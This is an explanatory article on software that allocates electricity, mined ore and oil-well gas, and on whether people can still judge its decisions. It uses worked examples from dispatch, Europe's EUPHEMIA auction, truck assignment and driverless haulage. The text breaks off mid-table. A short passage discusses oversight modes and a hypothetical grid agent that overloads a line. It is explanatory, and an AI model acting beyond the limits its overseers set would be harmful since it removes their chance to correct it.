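# Automated Allocation of Energy, Minerals and Food: Keeping Decisions Open to Human Judgement

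## What does it take to judge an allocation of resources?

An allocation of resources is a decision about who gets how much of something scarce, from which source and when. Electricity grids, mines, farms and food shops need such decisions throughout the day, and programs called *allocation systems* now make or propose many of them. People are still responsible for the results, such as a blackout or a warehouse of spoiled vegetables, and they can only handle that responsibility properly if they can tell a good decision from a bad one while there is still time to change it. This is sometimes easy, but when it is impossible, the reasons often have little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

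Every allocation problem has a resource, claimants who want it, an *objective* and *constraints*. The objective is the quantity that the system has to minimise or maximise, such as total cost. Constraints are conditions that every permitted decision must satisfy, such as the most that a power line can carry. Economic dispatch is an example. *Dispatch* means telling power plants, batteries or vehicles what to do in the next minutes or hours. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005, quoted in the US Department of Energy's *The Value of Economic Dispatch* (2005), defines economic dispatch as running power plants so as to produce energy at the lowest cost, serve consumers reliably and respect the limits of plants and transmission lines. Generating capacity is the resource here, consumers are the claimants, lowest cost is the objective, and reliable service and the equipment's limits are the constraints.

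### Two power plants

Suppose demand is 150 megawatts (MW) for one hour. Plant A offers up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and plant B offers up to 100 MW at $50. If *a* and *b* are the two plants' outputs in MW, the problem is to minimise 20*a* + 50*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 150, with each output between 0 and 100.

The cheapest allocation runs plant A, the cheaper of the two, at its full 100 MW and takes the remaining 50 MW from plant B, for a total cost of $2,000 + $2,500 = $4,500. No other allocation costs less, because A cannot supply more than 100 MW, so B must supply at least 50 MW, and each further megawatt moved from A to B adds $30.

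If demand rises by one megawatt, the extra MWh comes from B and costs $50, because A is full. That $50 is the *shadow price* of electricity in this hour, which is how much the total cost would change if one more unit were needed. Capacity has a shadow price too. One more megawatt of capacity at A would replace one from B and save $30, while one more at B would save nothing, because half of B is already idle.

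Real dispatch follows the same principle under many more conditions. The US Department of Energy lists constantly changing demand, generators that cannot respond instantly, the need for reserves in case of breakdowns, environmental law, water levels and fuel supplies, but still describes the calculation as relatively mechanical.

### Where computed allocation came from

An allocation between two plants can be worked out without any theory. The general method for larger problems goes back to Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician at Leningrad State University. The Soviet Plywood Trust had asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines of unequal speed to get the most output in a fixed mix. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1939) described a plan that produced 5 per cent more than the simplest division of the work, with no new equipment.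 Kantorovich also noticed that many other problems had the same mathematical form, including sharing fuel between power stations and locomotives, matching ores to grades of steel, and dividing arable land among crops when irrigation water is limited. Economists now call this linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums.

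Kantorovich looked for a set of numbers, one per product, which he called resolving multipliers. Once these are known, most of the plan follows immediately. In the plywood case, they reduced the search from 32 unknowns to four. Kantorovich (1975) recalled in *Mathematics in Economics* that the multipliers began as a computing aid and that their economic meaning became clear a little later. They are shadow prices, a name he credited to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with him. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, defined them as the rate at which the minimum cost falls when more of a good becomes available, which is what the $30 for capacity at plant A measures.

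Checking a solution can be much faster than finding one, which matters for oversight. In 1939, solving a complex case by hand could take Kantorovich five or six hours, while checking a finished solution took 10 to 15 minutes.

### Four ways to judge a decision

Someone deciding whether an allocation should stand can work out the allocation again, inspect the reasoning behind it, check properties of the result, or wait and see what happens.

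Making the decision again is the most demanding way to judge an allocation. It takes all the data the system had, the skill to solve the problem, and enough time to do so, which was most of a working day for the plywood plan. This produces a second answer to compare with the first, but the two are only as independent as their inputs. If both start from the same mistaken forecast of demand, they will match and both be wrong.

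Inspecting the reasoning means reading the objective, the constraints, the data and the steps between them. This takes less skill than finding the answer, since following a step is easier than inventing it, but it requires access, and longer reasoning takes more time to inspect. It can also catch faults that recalculation misses. In 2005 independent power producers complained that American utilities used dispatch to favour their own plants. The US Department of Energy concluded that many of these complaints were really about rules on contracts and transmission that kept some plants off the list of candidates before the calculation began. Suppose that in the example such a rule excludes a plant C, which offers 100 MW at $30. The $4,500 dispatch is still the cheapest for the list as it stands, but with C included the hour would cost $3,500. A reviewer would find that $1,000 difference only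 by asking how the list was drawn up.

The third way ignores the reasoning and looks at the answer. Does supply equal demand? Is every plant within its limits? Would any swap lower the cost? For linear problems Koopmans gives a complete test in terms of shadow prices: every process in use makes zero profit, no available process would make a positive one, anything left over has a price of zero, and no price is negative. The two-plant dispatch passes. Each MWh from A is worth $50, of which $20 pays for production and $30 for A's scarce capacity, leaving nothing. Each MWh from B is worth $50 and costs $50, and B's spare capacity has a price of zero. A checker needs the answer, the prices and the problem data, some arithmetic, and the knowledge of which properties matter. (Evidence that comes with a solution for this purpose is a *certificate*.)

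Such a test cannot show whether the data are correct. Kantorovich gave this warning about farmland, where a planner knows the expected yields only roughly and a wrong yield can produce a wrong plan. He answered that errors tend to average out over many choices. In his example, the larger of two eggs may be rotten, but choosing the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 is still a sound policy. This is a fair defence of using the method across a whole economy, but it offers little reassurance to someone who must approve one plan for one district.

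Judging an allocation by its outcome takes no understanding of the method, but it does take measurements, a decision whose failure people can survive, and something to compare the result with. The need for a comparison is easy to forget. Kantorovich described three excavators with three kinds of earth-moving to do, 20,000 cubic metres of each. The best division of the work took 282 hours. A poor one took 322 hours, 14 per cent longer, even though every machine was busy throughout and every work norm was met. A site manager who saw only that result and the usual indicators would not have known that any time had been lost.

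*Evaluative capacity* is the ability of the people responsible to tell, in the time available, whether a decision is good enough to stand. It depends on which of these four ways they can use with the time, information and skill they have, so it varies with the person and the situation. An engineer has far more of it with a spreadsheet and a free afternoon than at three in the morning with thirty seconds to answer an alarm. An operator can do the job without proof that a plan is the best possible, and quite different plans may cost nearly the same.

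### How a decision can exceed that capacity

Speed is the clearest limit on human judgement. Smart grids balance loads within milliseconds, and automatic protection has to stop an electrical failure before it spreads. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) assign such tasks to full automation because people are physically too slow to act. A person can approve the design beforehand or study the event afterwards, but cannot judge the decision while it can still be changed.

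Decisions can also be easy to judge individually but too numerous for people to check all of them. A full-time checker who spends 10 to 15 minutes on each plan gets through 32 to 48 in an eight-hour day. Suppose a food retailer with 200 shops and 10,000 products sets an order for every product in every shop each morning. Any shop manager could say whether a given order looks sensible, but the retailer sets two million a day. More staff or a well-chosen sample helps when there are too many decisions to check, but neither helps when decisions are made in milliseconds.

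Complexity is harder to define, because size alone does not make a plan hard to check. Kantorovich's 1939 method could pick the best plan from what he called "millions or even billions of conceivable possibilities", and a person could still check the result quickly. But the price test above relies on quantities that can go up or down in small steps. A power plant is either on or off, so the linear model does not cover *unit commitment*, which means deciding in advance which plants to switch on and when. Fifty such plants allow more than a thousand trillion combinations for a single hour. A person can confirm that a proposed combination meets demand and add up its cost, but still not know whether a much cheaper one exists.

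Delay also makes an allocation hard to judge. A field's yield this year depends partly on what grew there before, so a sowing plan that looks excellent in its first autumn may look poor after a full rotation. It takes far longer to learn whether a mine or a power station was a good investment. When the consequences arrive too late to change the decision, waiting for them may help only with the next one, and the other ways of judging all depend on forecasts. For plans that span several generations, Koopmans thought the most an economist could recommend was the signal the present generation gives its successors.

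These four problems can occur together. A grid decision may be fast, complex and one of thousands. It is still useful to identify which problem is making the decision hard to judge, because extra staff, extra computing power and extra patience each help with different ones.

### Disagreement about the objective

People can fully understand a decision and still dispute it. In 2005 the US Congress took an interest in "efficient dispatch", a rule that would make grid operators always run more fuel-efficient gas plants before less efficient ones to save natural gas, even when a different order would be cheaper. The US Department of Energy was sceptical, arguing that consumers would pay more for benefits that might not cover the extra cost. Both sides could evaluate a dispatch, but they disagreed about what it should achieve.

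The two-plant example shows the same split if A burns coal, B burns gas, and the objective is the lowest emissions. The best dispatch is now 100 MW from B and 50 MW from A, which costs $6,000. Checking can't settle whether cleaner air is worth the extra $1,500.

Koopmans took the point further with a deliberately stark model of a resource that people cannot live without, fully recycle or replace. If the objective gives equal weight to everyone who lives before the resource runs out, they all receive the same share. If it discounts the future, earlier people get more than later people, and the resource runs out sooner. Each plan is optimal for its own objective. In Koopmans's view, the choice between objectives belongs to society, which makes it through its institutions, laws and customs, usually only implicitly. He thought an economist takes part in that choice as a citizen as well as an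 expert.

He thought the two problems were still connected, because most decision makers will want to know what an objective would lead them to do before they commit to it. People who cannot work out the consequences of an objective are badly placed to choose one. Kantorovich faced a similar difficulty in Soviet planning, where models described industrial production better than what consumers wanted, so the right objective was hard to write down.

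### Kinds of software, and how much they may do alone

An *optimiser* is a program that searches for the decision that best meets a stated objective within stated constraints. Linear programming is the standard example. Because someone wrote the objective down, an overseer can read it and compare the decision with it.

A *learned model* gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated trials instead of from hand-written rules. It usually has no list of reasons to inspect, so an overseer can judge only its answer and the outcome. Many allocation systems combine a learned model that forecasts demand, for instance, with an optimiser that divides the supply, and the two parts need different kinds of scrutiny.

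An *AI agent* is a system built on a general-purpose AI model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. It may gather the data, choose the constraints and run an optimiser itself, so the person in charge has to judge how it framed the problem as well as the solution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The agent's plan could have passed every check against the constraints on file, since none of them covered the line's need for maintenance.

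The other kinds can exceed human judgement too. Shah and colleagues use AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to explain why oversight gets hard once a system is more capable than its overseer. A person looking at one of AlphaGo's moves may be unable to say how good it is. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and whose grasp of proteins, they say, far exceeds that of any human. Both programs fall far short of the general ability that the paper is mainly about, which it sets at the level of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A unit-commitment optimiser is even narrower, yet its operators may be just as unable to say whether a better schedule exists.

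Systems of the same kind can differ in how much they are allowed to do alone. In the example of the two plants, a program could display "100 and 50" and leave the operator to instruct the plants, which is advice. It could prepare the instructions and hold them until the operator agrees, which is action subject to approval. Or it could send them at once. Sharma and Pursiainen instead describe four modes of oversight, drawn from earlier literature and international standards. In one, a person must approve each high-impact action. In another, the system acts without approval while a supervisor watches and can interrupt it and take back control. In a third, it acts without approval and without such a supervisor. In the fourth, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation, and the system works within them. Sharma and Pursiainen expect real infrastructure to switch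 between modes or run several at once.

Any kind of software can operate at any of these levels. A forty-line optimiser may control a battery unsupervised, while an AI agent may only draft a plan for a committee. Having the right to approve a decision also doesn't make someone able to evaluate it. An operator who has ten seconds to accept a schedule for fifty plants is allowed to refuse it but has no way of knowing whether they should.

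## Which energy decisions are already automated?

Software makes most of the routine decisions in a modern electricity market, while people mainly set the terms it works under. A person has less time to intervene as delivery approaches, from hours on the day before to none once power is flowing.

| Step | What software decides | What people set or can change | Time for a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|
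| Offers | Often the price and volume of each offer | Costs, strategy and limits on risk | Hours before an auction, minutes or less afterwards |
| Unit commitment | Which plants to switch on, where scheduling is central | Plants' costs and technical limits, extra plants for security | Hours |
| Day-ahead clearing | Accepted orders, prices and flows between regions | Order types, network limits, the time allowed for the calculation | Up to 30 minutes of calculation in Europe |
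| Dispatch | Output of each plant and battery | Demand forecasts, line limits, manual instructions | About five minutes in Australia and Texas |
| Frequency control | Small, constant corrections to output | Reserves and response settings | None in the first seconds |

The day before delivery, owners of power plants offer their output to the market. In much of the United States, they also tell the grid operator what it costs to start each plant and how long it must then run. The operator's optimisation software uses this information to decide which plants will run and when, a process called unit commitment. Operators can add a plant if they think the grid will otherwise be short of power. In most of Europe, owners decide for themselves whether to start a plant. If a gas plant is expensive to start, selling a single hour of output may not cover that expense, so its owner can make an all-or-nothing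 offer covering several hours. These offers make Europe's auction hard to solve.

### What Europe's auction algorithm maximises

A program called EUPHEMIA chooses which orders to accept in Europe's main electricity auction, held at noon Central European Time for every period of the following day. It also sets a price for each bidding zone, an area within which everyone trades at the same price. Power exchanges collect the orders, and transmission operators supply the network limits. EUPHEMIA first went live in February 2014, according to *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024) by the NEMO Committee, the joint body of Europe's power exchanges.

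EUPHEMIA maximises economic surplus, which has three parts. Consumer surplus is what buyers said they would pay minus what they do pay. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus what they asked for. The third part, congestion rent, is the value of scarce transmission capacity, which equals the price difference between two zones multiplied by the flow between them. The payments cancel out when these are added together, and for simple orders this leaves

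maximise Σ *P*<sub>b</sub>*v*<sub>b</sub> − Σ *P*<sub>s</sub>*v*<sub>s</sub>

where *P* is the price in an order, *v* is the volume accepted, *b* runs over buyers and *s* over sellers. The formula contains no market prices. N-SIDE's *Maximizing Economic Welfare in Euphemia* (2026), by the Belgian company that develops the program, explains that EUPHEMIA chooses the orders first and looks for prices to match them afterwards. It also assumes that bids reflect what power is really worth to buyers and what it really costs sellers. If a seller asks €80 for power that costs €50 to make, EUPHEMIA counts the €80.

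For simple orders, which the program can accept in part, N-SIDE shows that any result achieves this objective if it obeys a few market rules. Supply must match demand, lines must stay within capacity, no accepted order may lose money, and no order that would have made money may be rejected. Some further rules cover congestion revenue. Together, these rules are essentially Koopmans's price test.

### Why a profitable order can lose

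That test fails with all-or-nothing orders. In the earlier example, now in euros, plants A and B can each supply 100 MW, at €20 and €50 respectively, and buyers need 150 MW for an hour at almost any price. B sets the price at €50.

Plant D now joins the market with an all-or-nothing offer of 60 MW at €30. At a price of €50, the offer looks profitable. But if the market accepts it, A only has to supply 90 MW and B isn't needed. The price falls to €20, because at any higher price A's owner would want to sell its last 10 MW too. D would then receive €1,200 for power it offered at €1,800. EUPHEMIA may not accept a block order at a loss, so it has to reject D. The price then returns to €50, so the rejection looks like a mistake to D's owner, who offered to sell at €30.

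The exchanges call D a *paradoxically rejected* order. Accepting it would have cut the cost of supply from €4,500 to €3,600, so the rule against losses adds €900 to the cost of supply in this hour. American markets usually accept such a plant and cover its loss with a separate payment.

If an auction had only one block order, it would be easy to try both accepting and rejecting it, but real auctions contain thousands, and some depend on each other. A linked order can require another order to be accepted first, and in the simplest case the market can accept only one order from an exclusive group. EUPHEMIA therefore has to search through combinations of accepted and rejected orders. Without block orders, ordinary commercial software could solve the problem, according to the NEMO Committee.

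In a small example from the public description, EUPHEMIA first allows any fraction of a block order to be accepted, which gives a surplus of 3,500. This solution is invalid because it accepts fractions of two blocks, but no valid solution can beat it. The program then tries both rejecting and accepting one of the two blocks. Rejecting it gives a valid solution worth 3,050. Accepting it gives 3,440, but no set of prices fits that selection, so the program rules it out and continues from there. It reaches 3,300 with a fraction of a third block, and splits the problem again. Rejecting the third block gives a valid solution worth 3,200 and accepting it gives at most 3,100, so the search can stop with 3,200 as the best valid result.

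### What the time limit means

Suppose the time had run out just after the 3,440 selection failed. EUPHEMIA would have had a valid solution worth 3,050 and a proof that nothing could exceed 3,440. The difference of 390 is the *optimality gap*, the most by which a solution could fall short of the best possible one. The actual shortfall would have been only 150, but no one could have known that without finishing the search.

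EUPHEMIA's time limit affects how good a result the market gets, and sometimes whose order it accepts. After finding a valid solution, EUPHEMIA tries to add rejected block orders back one at a time, and stops when about three minutes remain for the other calculations. This search can miss an improvement that needs two changes at once. The owner of a rejected order who sees only the published prices can't tell whether accepting it was impossible or the search didn't find a way.

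A faster computer also examines more solutions in the same time. Even on one machine, two runs may differ, because EUPHEMIA divides the work among parallel processes that can finish in a different order each time. Its developers reduce this problem by measuring time by the amount of computation done instead of in seconds. This helps anyone who audits an auction by running it again, because timing is then less likely to cause a different answer.

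### The move to 15-minute trading

On 30 September 2025, the exchanges ran the first day-ahead auction with 15-minute periods, though Ireland and Northern Ireland did not switch. Wind and solar output can change a lot within an hour, and shorter periods let sellers offer what they expect to produce. *SDAC's move to 15-minute market time units* (2025), by the developer N-SIDE, counts 168 periods where there used to be 24, because quarter-hour, half-hour and hourly orders now exist side by side. The exchanges raised the time limit on the calculation from 17 minutes to 30.

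The hourly price must equal the average of the prices for the shorter periods within it. Otherwise, traders could profit just by buying an hour and selling its parts. N-SIDE gives an example with half-hours. A buyer bids €100 per MWh for 300 MW over an hour. Sellers offer 200 MW in the first half-hour at €120 and 400 MW in the second at €50. The buyer can get only 200 MW for the full hour, so the bid and the second offer are both only partly accepted. A partly accepted order sets the price for its period, so the hourly price is €100 and the second half-hour's price is €50. The first half-hour's price must then be €150 to make the average €100, although nobody bid or offered €150.

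The rule can also produce a new kind of rejection. If the buyer bids €3,500, the same arithmetic gives €6,950 for the first half-hour, above the market's cap of €4,000. EUPHEMIA lowers that price to the cap, so the hourly price becomes the average of €4,000 and €50, which is €2,025. The buyer bid far more than that but gets only part of the order. N-SIDE says the market cannot avoid this while keeping its price caps and balancing its payments.

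The exchanges had disagreed about when the system would be ready. In April 2025, several said in GME's *Commitment to Timely Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit* (2025) that they were ready for a June start, and rejected another exchange's public doubts about the project's robustness. Three weeks after the eventual start, NEMO Committee's *Market Coupling Consultative Group Webinar* (2025) reported that 15-minute orders made up 83 per cent of the volume matched in the previous seven days.

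It also reported stress tests using the orders and network expected in 2026 and 2028. EUPHEMIA took an average of 8 minutes 46 seconds to find its first valid solution in the 2026 test and 11 minutes 4 seconds in the 2028 test. Each test simulated 362 auctions, of which one went over 30 minutes in the 2026 test and two in the 2028 test. This is good evidence that the auction will normally produce a result in time. But these times are for the *first* solution, so they don't show how close the final result is to the best one.

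If performance worsens, people can change the problem the program has to solve rather than change its answer. NEMO Committee's *Online workshop for Public Consultation on SDAC Product Methodology amendments proposals* (2026) proposes first adjusting the program's settings, then withdrawing optional order types such as linked families and exclusive groups, and changing the mandatory types last. However, the exchanges expect that removing half-hour and hourly orders would make the search harder, because traders would use block orders to tie quarter-hours together.

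The auction also depends on the systems around it. On 7 October 2025, one exchange's trading system could not take in the results because they contained unexpected negative volumes, and the exchange could not tell whether the results had been accepted or rejected. *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that preliminary results were an hour late and that traders were warned the joint auction might break up into separate ones. The final confirmations arrived a few minutes after the warning.

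### Batteries and short-term trading

Forecasts keep changing after the day-ahead auction. A wind farm that expected 80 MW may later expect 60, and its owner must buy the missing 20 or pay for the imbalance. European traders can use three intraday auctions, which also run on EUPHEMIA but with a seven-minute limit, or a continuous market where a program matches orders as they arrive. The intraday auctions fail more visibly than the day-ahead one. For delivery dates in 2025, the NEMO Committee lists reports on eight cancellations and 12 partial decouplings, in which some areas drop out of the joint auction. At three auctions a day, those 20 incidents are equal to just under 2 per cent of the year's intraday auctions.

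Batteries have more reason than most plants to automate their bids. A gas plant can base its offer on its fuel cost, but a battery that sells now gives up the chance to sell later. Suppose a battery buys 100 MWh at $20 per MWh and can return 85 MWh of it. Selling at $80 brings in $6,800 for power that cost $2,000, but if the price reaches $200 that evening, waiting would have brought in $17,000. A sensible offer therefore depends on a forecast of prices for the rest of the day and must be revised whenever that forecast changes.

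Battery owners use bidding software, such as Tesla's Autobidder, because people can choose a strategy but can't reconsider every number in a market that runs every five minutes. Australia's main electricity market has 288 five-minute periods a day, and a bidder can divide its energy offer for each period among ten price bands. That makes 2,880 volumes a day for one battery, not counting any reserves it offers, and owners can revise them until shortly before each period. Texas also dispatches every five minutes. Bidding software typically combines price forecasts, often from learned models, with an optimiser that plans when to charge and discharge.

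The extent to which people have handed over the decision is harder to establish. A trader may choose the price and let a program split the order into smaller pieces. Another may set a daily limit on losses and leave every price to the program. Both would send orders through the same electronic connection, so a count of machine-submitted orders can overstate how many decisions software made alone. For the same reason, a percentage of "algorithmic" trades in Australia, Texas or Europe means little without a definition of what it counts. (Whether bidding programs could learn to keep prices high together is a separate concern.)

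### Dispatch and frequency control

The grid operator takes over close to delivery. In Australia and Texas, an optimiser uses the latest offers, measurements, demand forecast and line limits to send most plants and batteries a new target every five minutes. Operators can correct a wrong input, tighten a limit or instruct a plant directly. They do not approve each target, and they usually could not check a full set before the next one replaced it. In Great Britain's balancing market, control-room engineers make more of these choices themselves.

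Demand also changes between dispatches, and a large plant can fail without warning. The first sign is a change in frequency, which should stay close to 50 hertz in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. It falls when demand exceeds supply. Many plants and batteries measure it themselves and respond by a fixed rule called droop:

change in output = −(change in frequency ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop × rated output

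A 100 MW plant with a droop of 5 per cent on a 50-hertz grid raises its output by 4 MW when frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, provided it has capacity in reserve. It does this without instruction from the control room. A second program, automatic generation control, then sends corrections every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal.

People choose the droop setting and decide how much reserve to hold, but the response itself is automatic. An engineer can still easily understand and test the rule beforehand, so some of the most autonomous decisions on the grid are among the easiest to evaluate. The day-ahead auction is among the hardest, even though it has half an hour to run.

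### What machine learning does in control rooms

The industry first used learned models for forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* identifies short-term demand prediction with neural networks as one of the earliest uses. Forecasting suits learned models because the operator soon learns the actual demand and can measure the error.

Two large American grid operators have described what they want from the newer AI tools. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, discusses more accurate forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), along with information and recommendations to help operators respond faster in critical moments. PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, was cautious after its own trials. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024),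 it describes the technology's potential as enormous but expects it to take time, and lists five requirements for deploying AI and keeping it running.

These accounts fit the common claim that learned models rarely control the grid directly. Forecasts and recommendations leave the final decision to a person or a conventional optimiser. But two operators' descriptions of their own work are much weaker evidence than a survey of what the industry has installed. They date from November 2024 and August 2025, so they can't show what control rooms use in late 2026. They also leave out the private side of the market, where a learned model may help decide a battery's bids without anyone approving each one.

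The line between advice and control is also unclear. Suppose that in the two-plant example, a learned model forecasts demand of 170 MW when the true figure is 150 MW. If the forecast goes straight into the dispatch program, the program instructs plant B to produce 70 MW instead of 50 MW. The model only made a forecast, but that forecast raised B's output by 20 MW without anyone's approval. The optimiser still keeps B within its limits, and frequency control will correct the surplus within seconds. A model that set B's output directly would need another safeguard against instructions the plant could not safely follow.

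## Which decisions in mining, oil and gas are already automated?

Software drives the trucks and trains at some of the world's largest mines, and at many more it assigns each truck to a shovel. It also helps companies choose where to explore and what to dig, but people still approve those decisions. They have time to do so because a mining company can spend months debating a drilling target.

| Decision | Who can intervene | Use in 2025–26 | Main source of evidence |
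|---|---|---|---|
| Where to drill for ore | Geologists and managers, before drilling | Some exploration companies | The companies |
| What to dig, and when | Mine planners, over days or months | Standard at large open pits | Software makers and academic research |
| Which shovel a truck goes to | A controller, within minutes | Common at large open pits | Software makers, mines and academic research |
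| How a truck drives | Control-room staff and workers nearby | Hundreds of trucks in Western Australia, more elsewhere | Mines, with regulators' reports on single incidents |
| How a train drives | Controllers in Perth | Rio Tinto's iron-ore railway | Rio Tinto |
| How much a well produces | Control-room staff | Early use at ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company | ADNOC and its supplier |

### Choosing where to drill

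An exploration company has a limited budget and many places it could drill. Survey flights measure magnetism and gravity, soil samples contain traces of metal, and old drilling records show what lies underground at a few points. A machine-learning model can combine these data into a map of where ore is likely. Another program can then rank possible drill holes by how much the company would learn from each.

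A drill hole is valuable if its result could change what the company does next, so the best hole to drill isn't always the one most likely to hit ore. Suppose a deposit has a 20 per cent chance of being large, and a mine there would earn $500 million if it is and lose $100 million if it isn't. Building the mine without more drilling has an expected value of 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 100 = $20 million. If one hole could show whether the deposit is large, the company would build only if it was, and the expected value would rise to 0.2 × 500 = $100 million. The hole is therefore worth up to $80 million. A hole where everyone already expects ore could hit it and still be worth nothing, because the company would have made the same decision without drilling it.

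It also means a single result is weak evidence about how good the program is. In this example, even good advice leads to disappointment four times out of five. A fair test would need many holes and a record of where geologists would have drilled without the program.

The best-known company in this field is KoBold Metals, an American firm backed by Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates. Its Mingomba copper project in Zambia is weak evidence that AI can discover deposits, because the deposit was already known. The trade site Mining Technology reported that KoBold was buying a majority stake in the project, formerly called the Lubambe Extension Project, and planned to use AI on the drilling data. AI may have improved the company's understanding of the deposit. KoBold has started developing the mine and expects production in the early 2030s, according to a Reuters report that Mining Weekly carried in March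 2026. *Digging for Green Tech*, an article about the company, called its approach unproven because it uses data from some parts of the world to find metal in others, where the geology may be very different.

### Computing a mine plan

After drilling has mapped a deposit, planning software divides the ground into blocks and estimates what each is worth. Waste rock has a negative value, because moving it costs money. In an open pit, a block can come out only after the blocks above it, so the basic problem is to

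maximise Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, with *x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>j</sub> whenever block *j* has to come out before block *i*

where *v* is a block's value and *x* is 1 if the mine removes the block and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an ore block worth $10 million lies under three waste blocks that cost $2 million each to move, so digging it out earns $4 million. A second ore block is worth $5 million and also lies under three waste blocks, so on its own it would lose $1 million. But if one of those waste blocks already has to move for the first ore block, the second adds $1 million to the plan's profit.

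These blocks are all-or-nothing, like the block orders in Europe's electricity auction, but this problem is much easier because some best solution would use only whole blocks even if the rules allowed fractions. Koopmans's price test therefore works, and a checker with the right prices can confirm that no other pit would be worth more.

The difficulty returns when planners also have to schedule when each block is dug. The mine can't dig more in a year than its trucks and processing plant can handle, and these limits mean the best solution may again contain fractions of blocks. Planners usually accept an approximate schedule, then change it to make room for roads and equipment. They also know the ground only from drill holes, often tens of metres apart, so even a perfect calculation may include ore that isn't there.

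### How a truck gets its next job

At a large open pit, the truck-assignment system tracks the position and load of each truck and the queue at each shovel. Suppose a truck has just emptied its load at the crusher and could go to either of two shovels, North or South. At North, the truck being loaded needs two more minutes, and three others ahead in the queue will need three minutes each. At South, the truck being loaded needs three more minutes, and one other ahead in the queue will need four.

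| Minutes | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the shovel | 6 | 9 |
| Until the shovel is free | 11 | 7 |
| Truck waits | 5 | 0 |
| Shovel waits | 0 | 2 |
| Loading | 3 | 4 |
| Total until the truck is loaded | 14 | 13 |

If the goal is to load this truck as soon as possible, it should go to South, even though South is further away. If the goal is to save fuel, North may be better. The crusher may also need ore from both to get the right mixture.

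A good system also takes other trucks into account. Suppose a second truck, near South, could be loaded there in 12 minutes or at North in 20, and each shovel should get one of the two trucks. Sending the first truck to South and the second to North takes 13 + 20 = 33 truck-minutes. Sending the first to North and the second to South takes 14 + 12 = 26. The system therefore sends the first truck to North, which looks like a mistake to its driver, who has to queue there for five minutes.

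Now suppose the South shovel breaks down. The system takes it off the list and calculates a new job for each truck heading there. Sending them all to North may not help. If a round trip to North takes 18 minutes without waiting, and the shovel loads a truck every three minutes, six trucks keep it fully busy. A seventh only makes the queue longer, so an extra truck has a shadow price of zero until South is working again. The spare trucks could refuel or do another job.

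A controller can restrict a truck to one shovel, close a road or change the priorities. Checking every assignment is harder, because if 100 trucks each make three trips an hour, the system assigns a job every 12 seconds. The controller also can't judge the assignments from output alone, because poor assignments can waste time even when every machine is busy, as with Kantorovich's excavators.

### Driverless trucks and trains

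The same assignment system can send jobs to a driver's screen or straight to a driverless truck. A driverless truck follows a digital map, detects obstacles with sensors and stops if it loses its connection. Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue run hundreds of them in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron-ore region. Mines in Canada, Chile and China use them too.

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains from its Pilbara mines to the coast. The system, AutoHaul, controls speed and braking, while controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, set the routes and can stop a train. Australia's rail safety regulator approved driverless running in 2018, which was an outside check on the design but isn't evidence of how the trains have performed since. In May 2024 a driverless train hit stationary wagons near Karratha and derailed, without injuring anyone.

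### What the safety record shows

Driverless trucks have no driver to get hurt, so a working fleet of 50 keeps 50 people out of danger at any moment, even if the trucks crash as often as before. This matters because interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians are a leading factor in the most dangerous incidents at the state's mines, according to WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Reportable incidents*.

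However, people still work around the trucks, and automation can give them new reasons to go near one. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that lost their connection when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. The trucks stopped, as they should have. Two operators went to recover them manually, and the trucks drove forward as the operators tried to climb aboard.

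In May 2021, WorkSafe Western Australia recommended that mines define when a truck is safe to approach and make that state easy to recognise in the field. It also recommended reliable communication networks and asked mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control.

In February 2019 two of Fortescue's driverless trucks collided at low speed. Fully Loaded reported that the regulator stressed that people in control rooms on site and in Perth run these systems, that they must be competent, and that someone must verify local conditions. People in Perth know about a damaged road only if an instrument or a colleague on site reports it. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* adds that regulators across the Asia-Pacific region were still looking for gaps in the safety research.

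These investigations show how driverless haulage can fail, but counting them wouldn't show how often it does. According to the state's list, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Mines safety significant incident reports*, the numbering has gaps and the department may have revised or deleted reports. Comparing driverless and ordinary trucks fairly would require incidents per hour or per kilometre for both on similar roads.

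Independent research started late. Driverless trucks had worked in the Pilbara for more than a decade before Pascoe (2020), in *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, published what the thesis calls the first evaluation of such incidents at a mine. Pascoe compared their causes with the experiences of people who worked alongside the trucks. The evidence is good that automation takes drivers out of danger, but much weaker that driverless trucks crash less often. (The state has had a code of practice for this equipment since the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015).)

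### Automated wells

On many modern drilling rigs, a program adjusts the force on the drill bit to keep it cutting at a steady rate. The driller can take over at any time. Most claims about how well this works come from drilling companies and equipment makers.

ADNOC uses a system called RoboWell to run wells that are already producing. (In the oil industry "well control" usually means preventing blowouts, which is a different job.) RoboWell adjusts valves and the supply of lift gas, which is gas that operators inject into a well to make the oil lighter and easier to raise. Lift gas is often scarce, so sharing it between wells is an allocation problem. Suppose two wells respond to it as follows:

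| Extra barrels of oil a day | Well 1 | Well 2 |
|---|---|---|
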